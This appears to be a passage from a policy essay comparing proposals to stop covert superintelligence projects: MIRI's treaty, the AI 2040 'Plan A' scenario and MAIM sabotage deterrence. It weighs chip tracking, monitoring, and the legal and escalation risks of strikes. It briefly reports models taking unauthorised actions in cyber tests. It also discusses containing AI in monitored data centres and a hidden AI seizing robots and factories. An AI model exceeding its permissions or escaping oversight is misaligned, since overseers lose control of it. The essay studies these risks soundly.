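The draft lists the kinds of research it would restrict, but MIRI admits that it does not yet have a good working definition or a settled way to verify the ban. This is a serious gap because an auditor at a former AI company would need to distinguish an engineer who is making a product run faster from one who is making its model smarter, and the same work may do both. A vague rule would also be hard to enforce in court, and a government that wanted to cheat could easily dispute what it covered.

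For training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the draft avoids part of the problem with a list of approved methods. Inspectors would look for methods not on the list, without having to judge how dangerous they were. An unfamiliar method would itself suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

Much of that research happens on a smaller scale. The post cites an early study of recent AI advances, which found that researchers had developed and tested about two-thirds of them with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. About two-thirds also needed less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Strict control of chips would therefore have blocked only about a third of these advances.

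MIRI replies that a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large model, so researchers eventually need a big run to test it. Inspectors would notice such a run on monitored chips, but a covert project could do it unnoticed on its own chips, as the post concedes. Ten thousand H100-equivalents would pass 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about 17 minutes at full speed.

AI systems that do research themselves would be even harder to control. Much of MIRI's optimism about a research ban comes from the small number of people who matter to the research. An official can interview 500 researchers, but a copied model can work in any building with enough chips to run it. The author wrote in November 2025 that, to their knowledge, AI systems were not yet good enough to drive progress, and gave this as a main reason to reach an agreement soon. The situation has since changed, and by September 2026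 Fortune (2026) was reporting calls for tools to slow down "automated AI development".

Scher and colleagues' plan is mostly designed to prevent training, and it lets people go on running the models they already have. They say that once a model can do a substantial share of AI research, governments would also have to control its use, which would take more invasive measures. They judged the plan technically sufficient "if implemented today". They kept those words when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, but the argument for them dates from autumn 2025 and needs redoing for the models that exist now.

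### A supervised project for comparison

Some critics have told MIRI that if a halt banned all frontier research, governments would not know what a hidden project could achieve with, say, 50,000 chips after ten years. The international authorities might therefore run a closely supervised "shadow" project, restricted to the resources they thought a covert one could have, to see how far it got.

MIRI's post takes no firm position on this idea. It says the idea sometimes sounds like a proposal that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff", and at other times like the ordinary security practice of a company hiring people to break into its own systems. If international supervision could make the development of superintelligence safe, the post argues, there would be little need for a halt in the first place. But it also counts knowing less every year about what a cheat might have built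 as a drawback. It leaves the decision to whoever negotiates the treaty.

The authorities would also have to decide how big to make the project. The high end of MIRI's range for the number of hidden chips is fifty times the low end. A project sized to the low end could be falsely reassuring, and one sized to the high end might build something more dangerous than any real cheat could. Others would also have reason to steal any methods the project discovered. It would probably be most useful early on, while its models were still weak, to check whether the 16-chip limit and the training thresholds were low enough. Plan A, a rival proposal, goes further and has supervised developers stay ahead of any hidden project.

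### Would leaders be frightened enough?

MIRI's case depends on governments finding the will to do any of this. It accepts that they lack it today, but thinks they would find it if they came to share "even a fraction" of its concern. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough, since governments take strict precautions against much smaller dangers.

Accepting the 10% figure would not settle whether to bomb a particular building. Suppose a president who accepts it hears of a suspected hidden site in a nuclear-armed country. If the intelligence is 50% likely to be right, and a real project there has a 20% chance of reaching superintelligence before anyone stops it, the chance that this site leads to extinction is 1%. The president would have to weigh that against the chance that an air strike starts a nuclear war. Someone who is nearly certain that superintelligence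 would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky is, would put the risk from the same site at about 10%. So leaders who share only a fraction of MIRI's concern might sign a treaty but be unwilling to enforce it against a major power.

Concern appears to be growing. MIRI (2025) wrote that several members of Congress had told it that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, had influenced their thinking. It added that there was "still a long way to go" before world leaders coordinated a response. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, reported that leaders at the United Nations called in September 2026 for reining in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. A memo that MIRI updated in October collects Chinese statements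 going back to 2017 as evidence that China is willing to engage on global AI governance. That willingness is encouraging, but it does not mean that China would let American inspectors into its military data centres.

The leading companies' behaviour suggests a more limited fear. Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions during cyber tests. Both were reportedly also working on more powerful models, and OpenAI had begun training one on 28 August.

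Those who do not fear losing control of a superintelligence would have the strongest reason to cheat. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, argues that any treaty will be vulnerable, because the gain from breaking it looks huge to anyone who thinks a superintelligence could be made to share human values. He suggests that states publicly agree to punish a defector by more than it stood to gain. This threat would help only if the other states could still punish the defector, and a state in control of a superintelligence might be able to stop them.

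The fear might also have to last for decades, through many changes of government, because Scher and colleagues expect the halt to continue that long if necessary. If the halt succeeded, there would be no disasters to remind people why it existed. The draft acknowledges that leaders who suspected a covert project might also conclude that the treaty had failed and that they should build superintelligence before someone else did.

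Without the shared fear, the ultimatum would be the first part of the agreement to fail. Few governments would risk war with China or the United States over missing paperwork. Neither country would be likely to approve intrusive inspections of its own military sites, and companies and universities would strongly resist the research ban. States might still sabotage one another's projects out of ordinary rivalry, with or without a treaty.

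Other parts of the agreement could go ahead even if governments had weaker motives than fear of extinction. Scher and colleagues list steps that governments could take now, such as locating AI chips, setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials and developing chips that report their own location. They note that worries about unemployment, terrorism or military instability could also lead people to support a halt. Export controls don't depend on fear of extinction, since the United States already restricts chip sales to China to stay ahead of it. But controls with that purpose give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and the agreement depends on China helping to run the monitoring.

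## The view that a small hidden remainder can be tolerated and outpaced

Plan A assumes that governments would miss some AI chips, and is designed to make those chips of little use to whoever hid them. It comes from *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race between AI companies that ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040*, written by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and others, recommends the policies in its scenario and predicts their effects.

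Scher and colleagues want to stop frontier AI development everywhere until someone can do it safely. Plan A lets development continue more slowly in monitored data centres and relies on the companies working there to stay ahead of any hidden project.

### How the deal would work

The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text but is not one of its authors, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Each government assumes that the other will cheat as much as it can. They take joint control of new chips by ordering the few firms that design and make them to sell only to licensed customers. They also look for existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and manufacturers' customer records lead to most of the others. They then move the chips they have found into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check the other's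 work.

The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to get ready. Kokotajlo expects the initial hardware to cost less than $10 billion and later equipment to add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of his July 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast.

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training models in these data centres, under a limit on ability that both governments raise together. They would publish their research but not their model weights. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what people intend. In the scenario, they would go on to superintelligence in 2040, once that work had succeeded.

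### How many chips could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project assumes the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. Figures for the hidden part differ by a factor of thirty, largely because they measure different things.

| Quantity | Share of world compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that the governments fail to trace (Alexander) | 1.5% | 3 million |
| Compute outside large data centres that owners could declare (Kokotajlo) | about 1% | 2 million |
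| The hidden Chinese project in one branch of the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| An example that one author uses to compare Plan A with a full halt | 0.05% | 100,000 |

The top two rows presumably include chips owned by careless or obscure owners worldwide, so no single project would have them all. Alexander also applies his figure to China alone, saying the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection. If China held between a tenth and a sixth of the world's compute, the uninspected 1.5% of its share would be 300,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to the size of the hidden Chinese project in the scenario.

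Tracing 98.5% of chips would be a big improvement on the 78% that Koopmanschap and Barten could match to an owner. Governments that could demand sales records should do better than outsiders. But if they still missed 5%, the hidden stock in 2029 would be 10 million H100-equivalents.

Smuggled chips are a particular problem because their sales records are false. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That is more chips than the whole hidden project has in the scenario. The Chinese government could probably find many of these chips, and if it wanted to cheat, it would have a supply that American investigators had already lost track of.

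A government could also hide forbidden work inside declared data centres. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose to verify a slowdown from companies' own logs of what their chips are doing. They think that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to deceive the auditors. Across 200 million H100-equivalents, a 6% error would be 12 million, or 24 times the size of the hidden Chinese project. Inspections of data centres under Plan A would have to be much more accurate. A reader of the launch post quotes a target of verifying 99.9% of the compute, which would still leave 200,000 H100-equivalents unverified.

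### How fast a hidden project would move

As one reader understood the Chinese branch, the hidden project matches top human experts in about 2043 and reaches superintelligence in about 2044. The reader found this baffling because a version of the scenario with no deal reaches superintelligence in 2031. Counting from early 2030, when the deal takes full effect, the hidden project needs about 14 years to reach superintelligence, while the open race needs one year.

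An author replied that the difference is mostly due to compute. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are doing AI research when the deal begins, and the hidden project has a two-hundredth of that.

These figures imply that cutting compute by a factor of 200 slows research by a factor of only about 14, as it would if research speed were proportional to the square root of compute. Under that rule, a project with 3 million H100-equivalents would need about six years, and one with 10 million would need about three. The rule is only a crude approximation of the paper's model, but it suggests that the plan is sensitive to the number of missing chips. Alexander reports that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade. That fits the rule if he means 1.5% of China's chips, but not if he means 1.5% of the world's.

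Worn-out hardware could slow the project further, and MIRI also counts on this. Another reader believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, the project would have to replace all its chips twice in 14 years.

A slow project also gives investigators more time to find it. If, for illustration, they had a 10% chance of finding it each year, they would have a 77% chance of finding it within 14 years but only a 47% chance within six. The Chinese branch leaves out this effect because it assumes that others can catch a covert project only at the start, while it is diverting chips.

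In the main scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and ways to check what a computer is doing without learning its secrets. The author who explained this thought governments would very likely detect a project of that size even without these inventions, but was less sure. Elsewhere, an author put the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds in a world like Plan A's and said the case for the plan did not depend on them. However, the governments' confidence by 2040 seems to depend partly on them.

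In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) calls the covert-project model a current best guess. He says that many of the team had different intuitions while writing it and that they remain substantially uncertain, and he thinks more work could improve it a lot. The dates 2043 and 2044 are therefore best read as the output of one run of a disputed model.

### Why the plan keeps a permitted frontier

A reader asked why governments with the will to carry out Plan A would not simply dismantle the chip industry. One of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that hidden chips could then matter more. A covert project with 100,000 chips would give its owner little strategic advantage while many companies were working openly with far more hardware, but it might give a great deal after a full halt. The author imagined a world in 2040 where talks about restarting AI development had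 dragged on for years, while a hidden project had made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and was a few years from automating AI research. The author added that it was not obvious which plan would turn out better.

A blanket suspension of known facilities has the same weakness. If it kept every visible company at today's level, a hidden project that passed that level would have no rival. Under Plan A, other countries would have spent years working with systems as capable as the best human experts, and would have far more chips to run them on. A suspension would probably delay a hidden project for longer, because the project would have little new research to copy, but it would leave everyone else worse off if the project succeeded.

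Alexander gives two other reasons for not going too slowly. First, agreements tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and by his count the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Second, chips and algorithms keep improving. Once a university's computers could train a dangerous system, governments could no longer hope to track all the computers capable of it.

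But Plan A itself pauses the permitted companies at the level of top human experts from the mid-2030s until about 2040, while any hidden project keeps advancing. In the Chinese branch's timeline, the hidden project is still about three years short of that level when the pause ends. If alignment research took until 2050, the companies would have to go ahead before they were ready or let the hidden project pass them.

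The most advanced AI that would still be permitted is also dangerous in itself. The safety case for the 2030s depends mainly on confining AI systems to data centres they cannot escape, where people and other AI systems monitor them. Alexander accepts that this would not contain a superintelligence. Some readers thought it would not contain a top human-level system either, and anyone who agrees with them has little reason to prefer a monitored race to a halt.

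A reader who favoured dismantling the chip industry was less afraid of covert projects. The reader argued that the United States and China would both be frightened of AI by then, and that nobody else could hide 100,000 chips. The reader thought there was a more than 70% chance that spies would find such a project, and that bombing would very likely follow. Even if a project built a very capable AI, it would still have to build robots and factories before it could defeat anyone, and others would notice. Under Plan A, the world would already be full of robots and giant data centres, and the same AI might need only to take over some of them.

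This is a strong objection, because the chips and machines that keep the permitted companies ahead would also be worth stealing. The claim that fear would prevent cheating is weaker because, as another participant pointed out, frightened governments might agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain by secretly exceeding it.

### Algorithms that a hidden project could copy or find

Plan A's rule that companies must publish their research helps hidden projects. The plan accepts this because openness lets each country see what the others are doing, and because companies will spend less on discoveries that competitors can copy at once. Progress is then meant to come mainly from adding chips, which a hidden project can't easily do. *AI 2040* describes researchers making progress on continual learning, meaning AI that learns on the job from small amounts of data. The news spreads around the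 world, and people debate publicly what to do, partly because the method would be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

Publication may not slow research much, since there are still benefits to being first and many researchers like to publish. According to one reader, Dean conceded in a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

If governments hold back a promising line of research, they also leave its easy discoveries to anyone willing to break the rules. A hidden project that found a hundredfold improvement could use 500,000 H100-equivalents to do what would otherwise take 50 million, which is half of what the world devotes to AI research when the deal begins.

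How likely this is depends on whether a small project can find such improvements. One participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. In the study that MIRI cites, about two-thirds of recent advances came from small experiments, which seems to conflict with that estimate. Both could be true if many of the methods found in small experiments help only in large models. In that case, a hidden project with half a million chips would be well placed, because it could run the small experiments and then use the results at a fairly large scale.

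One critic of Plan A would restrict publication instead and station Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant objected that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and that they are the two most able to run it in secret. The critic accepted that this would still be very bad news, but thought the delay made the restrictions worthwhile.

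### Mutually assured compute destruction

The permitted companies would keep adding chips, so if the deal collapsed in 2036, both countries would resume the race with much more computing power than they had in 2029. To prevent this, Plan A has each country give its rival the means to destroy any data centre it builds after the deal begins. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

The *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summary describes two ways to let each country disable its rival's new data centres. The rival could control a kill switch for the chips, or the data centres could be built in third countries. The United States would build in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build in Canada. Each could then destroy the other's data centres without bloodshed and, the authors hope, without starting a world war. The idea resembles an earlier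 proposal, "mutually assured AI malfunction", which the authors agreed to credit after one of its originators complained.

Larsen reports that Tom Davidson, who researches rapid AI progress, has criticised Plan A for piling up "dry tinder". While the deal lasts, its rules keep most of the new chips out of the research that leads to superintelligence. If the rules collapsed, the chips' owners could quickly switch them to that research.

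Destroying compute answers Davidson only if the kill switches work and somebody uses them in time. It would also leave intact the 200 million H100-equivalents that existed before the deal. In the version of the scenario with no deal, the race from that starting point takes only about two years.

Larsen suggests a version of the plan that holds AI back mainly by limiting chips instead of algorithms, which he thinks would also be easier to enforce. Someone in the launch discussion guessed that such a version could often gain 15 to 30 years. But with fewer permitted chips, the world would have a smaller lead over a hidden project. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, a hidden project with 500,000 would have 2.5% of the total instead of 0.25%. Limiting chips therefore weakens the argument that the world can outpace a hidden project, unless the limit also shrinks the hidden stock.

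Compute destruction would not affect hidden chips either. A government with a covert project would lose its new declared data centres along with its rival's, and its hidden chips would then make up a larger share of the remaining compute. This might make it slightly more willing to let the deal collapse.

### Acting on unclear evidence

One reader of the launch post doubted that officials would act on signs of cheating, and wrote a short scenario to show why. An Indian company releases a model that seems subtly cleverer than its test scores suggest, and its published paper leaves out too much for anyone to reproduce the work. The American agency responsible has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased models and about an offshore data centre that harms fish. By the time the agency raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the method,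 and everyone lets it pass because nothing terrible has happened.

The reader concluded that regulators could not slow progress in algorithms more than twofold in this way, and that companies and countries willing to bend the rules would gain an advantage. The reader conceded that good AI assistants would help the agency, but thought they would not fix its dysfunction. Alexander is more hopeful, and describes a future in which AI forecasters earn the trust of voters and politicians and make the harm from bad decisions clear to them.

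Regulators at least know about the Indian company in this story and can question it. Evidence of a hidden project might be a missing shipment of chips or a power line with no obvious purpose. Officials would have good reason to prefer an innocent explanation, because an accusation could end a deal that was making both countries rich. Another reader argued that states seldom break agreements openly and more often cheat in quiet, deniable ways that are too minor to provoke retaliation. A government ready to destroy its rival's data centres after a formal withdrawal might well hesitate to do so over 500,000 chips that may not exist.

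## The view that rivals would deter or sabotage a secret bid

Plan A's threat to destroy data centres draws on an older idea that doesn't require a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded, because the rival could dominate them if it kept control of the system, and everyone might die if it lost control. A government that expected sabotage would have less reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to stop nuclear powers from attacking each other.

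Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They offer MAIM partly as a prediction, which they say already describes relations between the leading AI powers, and partly as advice on keeping those relations from ending in war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, whereas MAIM threatens to act first. A country that relies on retaliation does not have to discover its enemy's plans, because it will notice a nuclear attack, but a country that relies on MAIM has to find a secret project while there is still time to stop it.

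### From spying to air strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalating measures. It starts with espionage to learn what the rival is building. Next comes covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders secretly disrupt training. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so the developers may blame a bug. If that fails, the attacker can openly use cyberattacks to disrupt data centres or their power supply. The next step is to bomb them, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

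The paper proposes that rivals discuss these steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. It also recommends building data centres far from cities and letting inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

MAIM has one advantage over police work and treaties. A spy agency needs no warrant, executive council vote or proof that would stand up in court, and it may know about a project that is secret from the public. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was hidden from most of the US Congress, but Soviet agents were inside it. Stalin used what they learned to speed up a Soviet bomb and did not try to sabotage the American one. The two countries were wartime allies and Los Alamos was far from Moscow, so the case proves little about sabotage, but it suggests that a government that discovers a rival's secret programme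 may prefer to copy it rather than sabotage it.

### What secrecy takes away

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Secrecy bears most heavily on four requirements.

| What deterrence needs | If the project is public | If the project is covert |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals see the project | Usually easy | Depends on spies or monitoring |
| Rivals recognise that it has crossed a red line | Difficult | Harder, with no public models or papers to judge by |
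| An attack would stop the work | Uncertain | Uncertain, and only possible at sites the attacker has found |
| The project's owner believes the threat | Depends on the rivals' resolve | Also depends on whether the owner expects discovery |

Secrecy weakens the first condition most, and that in turn weakens the others. A government that fully believes its rivals would bomb a superintelligence project can still start one if it thinks they will never find out.

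The red line would be hard to recognise even in a project that everyone could see. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They imagine copying an AI researcher 10,000 times and say that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that pace, if a rival took three months to notice, the project would already have made two and a half years of progress.

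Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. A rival already watching the right site could use that time, but much of it may pass before anyone starts looking for a covert project.

MIRI also doubts that there would be a clear moment to react to. AI systems take over research gradually, so a state could move towards recursive AI development without taking any single step that seemed to its rivals worth a war. A new model's abilities are also hard to predict, and developers can improve it considerably after training. A foreign government would have to rely on spies to judge all this.

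Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, while a recursion in an anonymous building might have no visible effect until it had succeeded.

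In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold warns that a state might miss signs that its rival was about to achieve dominance, or might misread normal activity and sabotage something harmless.

Inspections would help with both errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular, because the threat depends on a red line that nobody can monitor without inspections. A state could avoid this problem by threatening to sabotage data centres it can already see unless the rival lets inspectors in. Even then, the rival would open only the sites it had chosen to declare.

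### Are dangerous projects too big to hide?

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, answer much of this by arguing that a serious bid for superintelligence would be enormous. They say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, and they expect that a large American government project in the desert would be just as visible to China.

Hendrycks and Khoja also do not think a state could protect such a project by building it underground. Construction would take three to five times as long as for a normal data centre and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The world's largest supercomputer would be very hard to cool there, and adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively difficult. Rivals could also sabotage the site during the years of construction. They add that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax and that powerful states could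 cut off the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

These are good reasons to think that nobody could secretly build the world's largest AI data centre, but a covert project might not need one that big. Hendrycks and colleagues say that cooling a giant underground site is far harder than cooling a smaller one. If each of their 10,000 artificial researchers needed ten H100-equivalents, the project would need 100,000 H100-equivalents and a site drawing about 100 megawatts. If each needed only one, 10 megawatts would be enough, which is about the smallest site that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate. The researchers would need more chips for their experiments, but better algorithms would reduce the total.

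The satellite argument is also about finding buildings, but a covert project may hide only what its building is used for. From above, a data centre that serves millions of customers looks much like one where AI systems are designing their successors. Spies might tell them apart if the company's security were as poor as Hendrycks and Khoja describe, but a military programme would presumably be more secure.

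### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

Most steps on MAIM's escalation ladder are deterrence by denial, since sabotaging a project aims to make it fail. Only the threats at the top, against a rival's other assets, are deterrence by punishment. MIRI notes that strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate, but that denial may not deter anyone unless it makes failure almost certain.

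MIRI doubts that sabotage could guarantee that. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version of a model if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips may be spread over many sites with different hardware and operators, who can cut the power once they notice an attack. In the war games the essay's author has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but never stopped either. The author calls this a limited sample.

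In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a further problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A government loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it may as well try to continue.

Whether the threat of sabotage deters a government depends heavily on how well it can keep its project secret. Let *G* be the value the government places on superintelligence, *C* the cost of the project, and *p* the chance that rivals find the project and stop it. If rivals would stop the project but not punish the government for trying, the expected gain from trying is (1 − *p*)*G* − *C*. If *G* is $10 trillion and *C* is $100 billion, the expected gain is $900 billion even when rivals have a 90% chance of stopping the project.

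If rivals impose a loss, *L*, whenever they catch the project, the expected gain falls by *pL*. With a 90% chance of being caught, a punishment costing $1 trillion would cancel the gain. If secrecy cuts that chance to 50%, the punishment has to cost $9.8 trillion, which is nearly as much as the prize. Rivals therefore have to rely more on threats of general war when a project is better hidden.

Real leaders do not maximise expected dollars. MIRI points out that governments are often risk-averse and might avoid a project that would probably fail, even if its expected value were positive. A government that feared losing control of a superintelligence would also put a much lower value on *G*. But a government that believed its survival was at stake might accept almost any odds.

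Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it did not prevent superintelligence. A state racing ahead would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. Threats tied to the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, would encourage it to choose safer ones. And if it ignored warnings and refused to negotiate, other states would learn that its intentions were hostile. The first two effects could apply to a covert project whose leaders feared discovery, but the third could not, because other states can't warn or negotiate with a project they don't know about.

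Some critics doubt that governments would act even on good information. Peter Wildeford (who sets out his objections in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*), Oscar Delaney and David Abecassis argue that states may lack the foresight to take aggressive measures against a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the relevant agencies already spy on foreign technology and prepare cyberattacks against it. This seems right for the less aggressive measures, but a president would have to decide whether to bomb a data centre and would want to be much surer before doing so.

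### The 2026 proposal to prepare for strikes on China

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers what the United States should do if AGI is imminent or already exists. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the report on 27 August 2026. Press coverage concentrated on military strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes the report as a call for readiness drills that cover bombing Chinese data centres.

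CNAS's formal recommendation is milder. It asks the government to use a scenario exercise to explore when and how it might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. Stokes discusses strikes, including preventive ones before China has succeeded, and sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, on the French technology site Developpez.com.

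Other parts of the report weaken the case for striking. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. If he is right, a country that came second would have time to respond in other ways. He recommends diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China develops it first. He also warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor observable, which would leave a president with no obvious moment to act.

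华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese-language site in Canada, calls an American think tank's proposal for military strikes on Chinese data centres utterly reckless. It concedes that the think tank's report is not American policy but says that open discussion of such attacks damages relations. It also quotes the American arms analyst William Hartung, who warned that the strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers and objected to bombing data centres over what they might do in future.

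According to the same commentary, Stokes suggested at an event on 3 September that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency start working out what intelligence would justify such actions. The exercise would be useful even to people who oppose strikes, because the agencies might well conclude that they could not get the evidence. Stokes's scenario includes a surprise Chinese breakthrough, and with less warning the agencies would have less chance to establish which buildings mattered.

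### Acting on bad intelligence

Earlier in 2026, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), which relays a CNN story based on four anonymous sources. The report indicated that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after finding that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) adds that the analyst worked for US Special Operations Command. The American command responsible for the region did not immediately comment.

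This mistake would be even easier to make with a suspected AI project, because the chips in a covert project may be identical to those in a data centre used to recommend films, whereas nuclear components are distinctive. An air strike on the wrong site also can't be undone, while a boarding party that finds the wrong cargo can apologise and leave.

MAIM makes false alarms more likely in another way, because any rival that feels threatened may act alone. Suppose five states watch the same harmless data centre and each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking it for a bid for superintelligence. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 23%. Having more watchers also makes it more likely that someone will spot a real project.

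Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but say the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' work. On this view, agreed warnings and inspections would make a bad situation safer. This is a fair defence of the advice in MAIM, but it gives no reason to think that a strike on a nuclear power would stay limited.

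China would have to decide how to respond before it knew how far the attack would go. Its commanders might have only minutes to judge whether missiles flying inland were aimed at a data centre or at China's nuclear forces. If the covert project belonged to the military, the site might also support military communications, and destroying it could look like preparation for a larger attack. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but Iran was already at war with the United States and had no nuclear weapons.

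### What international law allows

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, with two main exceptions. A state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council may authorise force to deal with a threat to international peace.

Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, but far fewer accept a right to strike against dangers that might appear later. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. A covert AI project would usually provide a weaker justification for a strike than a weapons programme, since the attacker would have to show both what the system could do and that its owner was about to use it for an attack.

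Critics at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the bid for total dominance is itself unilateral and coercive and could count as an act of war. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the stakes. Norms may change, but a state that attacked before then would be breaking the existing rules, and its rivals could use the new ones against it. If the new rules let any country bomb a project that might one day dominate it, China could claim a right to strike data centres in Texas.

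The Security Council has more freedom than a single state because it can act on a threat to peace before any attack. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. The council could authorise a strike on a covert project in a small country without a powerful protector, but not on a Chinese or American project if that country objected.

Scher and colleagues try to solve this with a draft treaty whose members accept limited strikes in advance. That would help politically, but countries outside the treaty would not have agreed to the strikes, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

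Lesser measures raise fewer legal problems. International law has no general ban on peacetime espionage. A cyberattack that causes damage comparable to a bombing may count as a use of force. One that only spoils a training run probably would not, though it might still violate the target's sovereignty. In wartime, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones and avoid excessive harm to civilians. Many data centres serve hospitals and banks, so some would not be lawful targets even in a lawful war.

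### Would threats drive projects underground?

A government that expects its rivals to attack any AI project they can see has a reason to hide the next one. Companies do not hide their largest data centres now, partly because nobody is threatening to bomb them. MAIM depends on states being able to see their rivals' projects, and the threat of attack could end that visibility.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this problem and want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that protecting a project against every kind of attack would take so much time and effort that its owner would fall behind. Hiding a project would probably slow it too, because it would have to stay small. But falling behind matters less if the threat of attack also slows the leaders. This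 effect would be worst if rivals attacked any large project as soon as they found it, and smaller if they left ordinary data centres alone and reliably spared those that admitted inspectors.

MIRI's remedy is to draw the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A state could watch for those without knowing what any model could do, and a covert project would have trouble getting started. It would also mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Deterrence on these terms would be close to the international agreement that MIRI proposed later that year.

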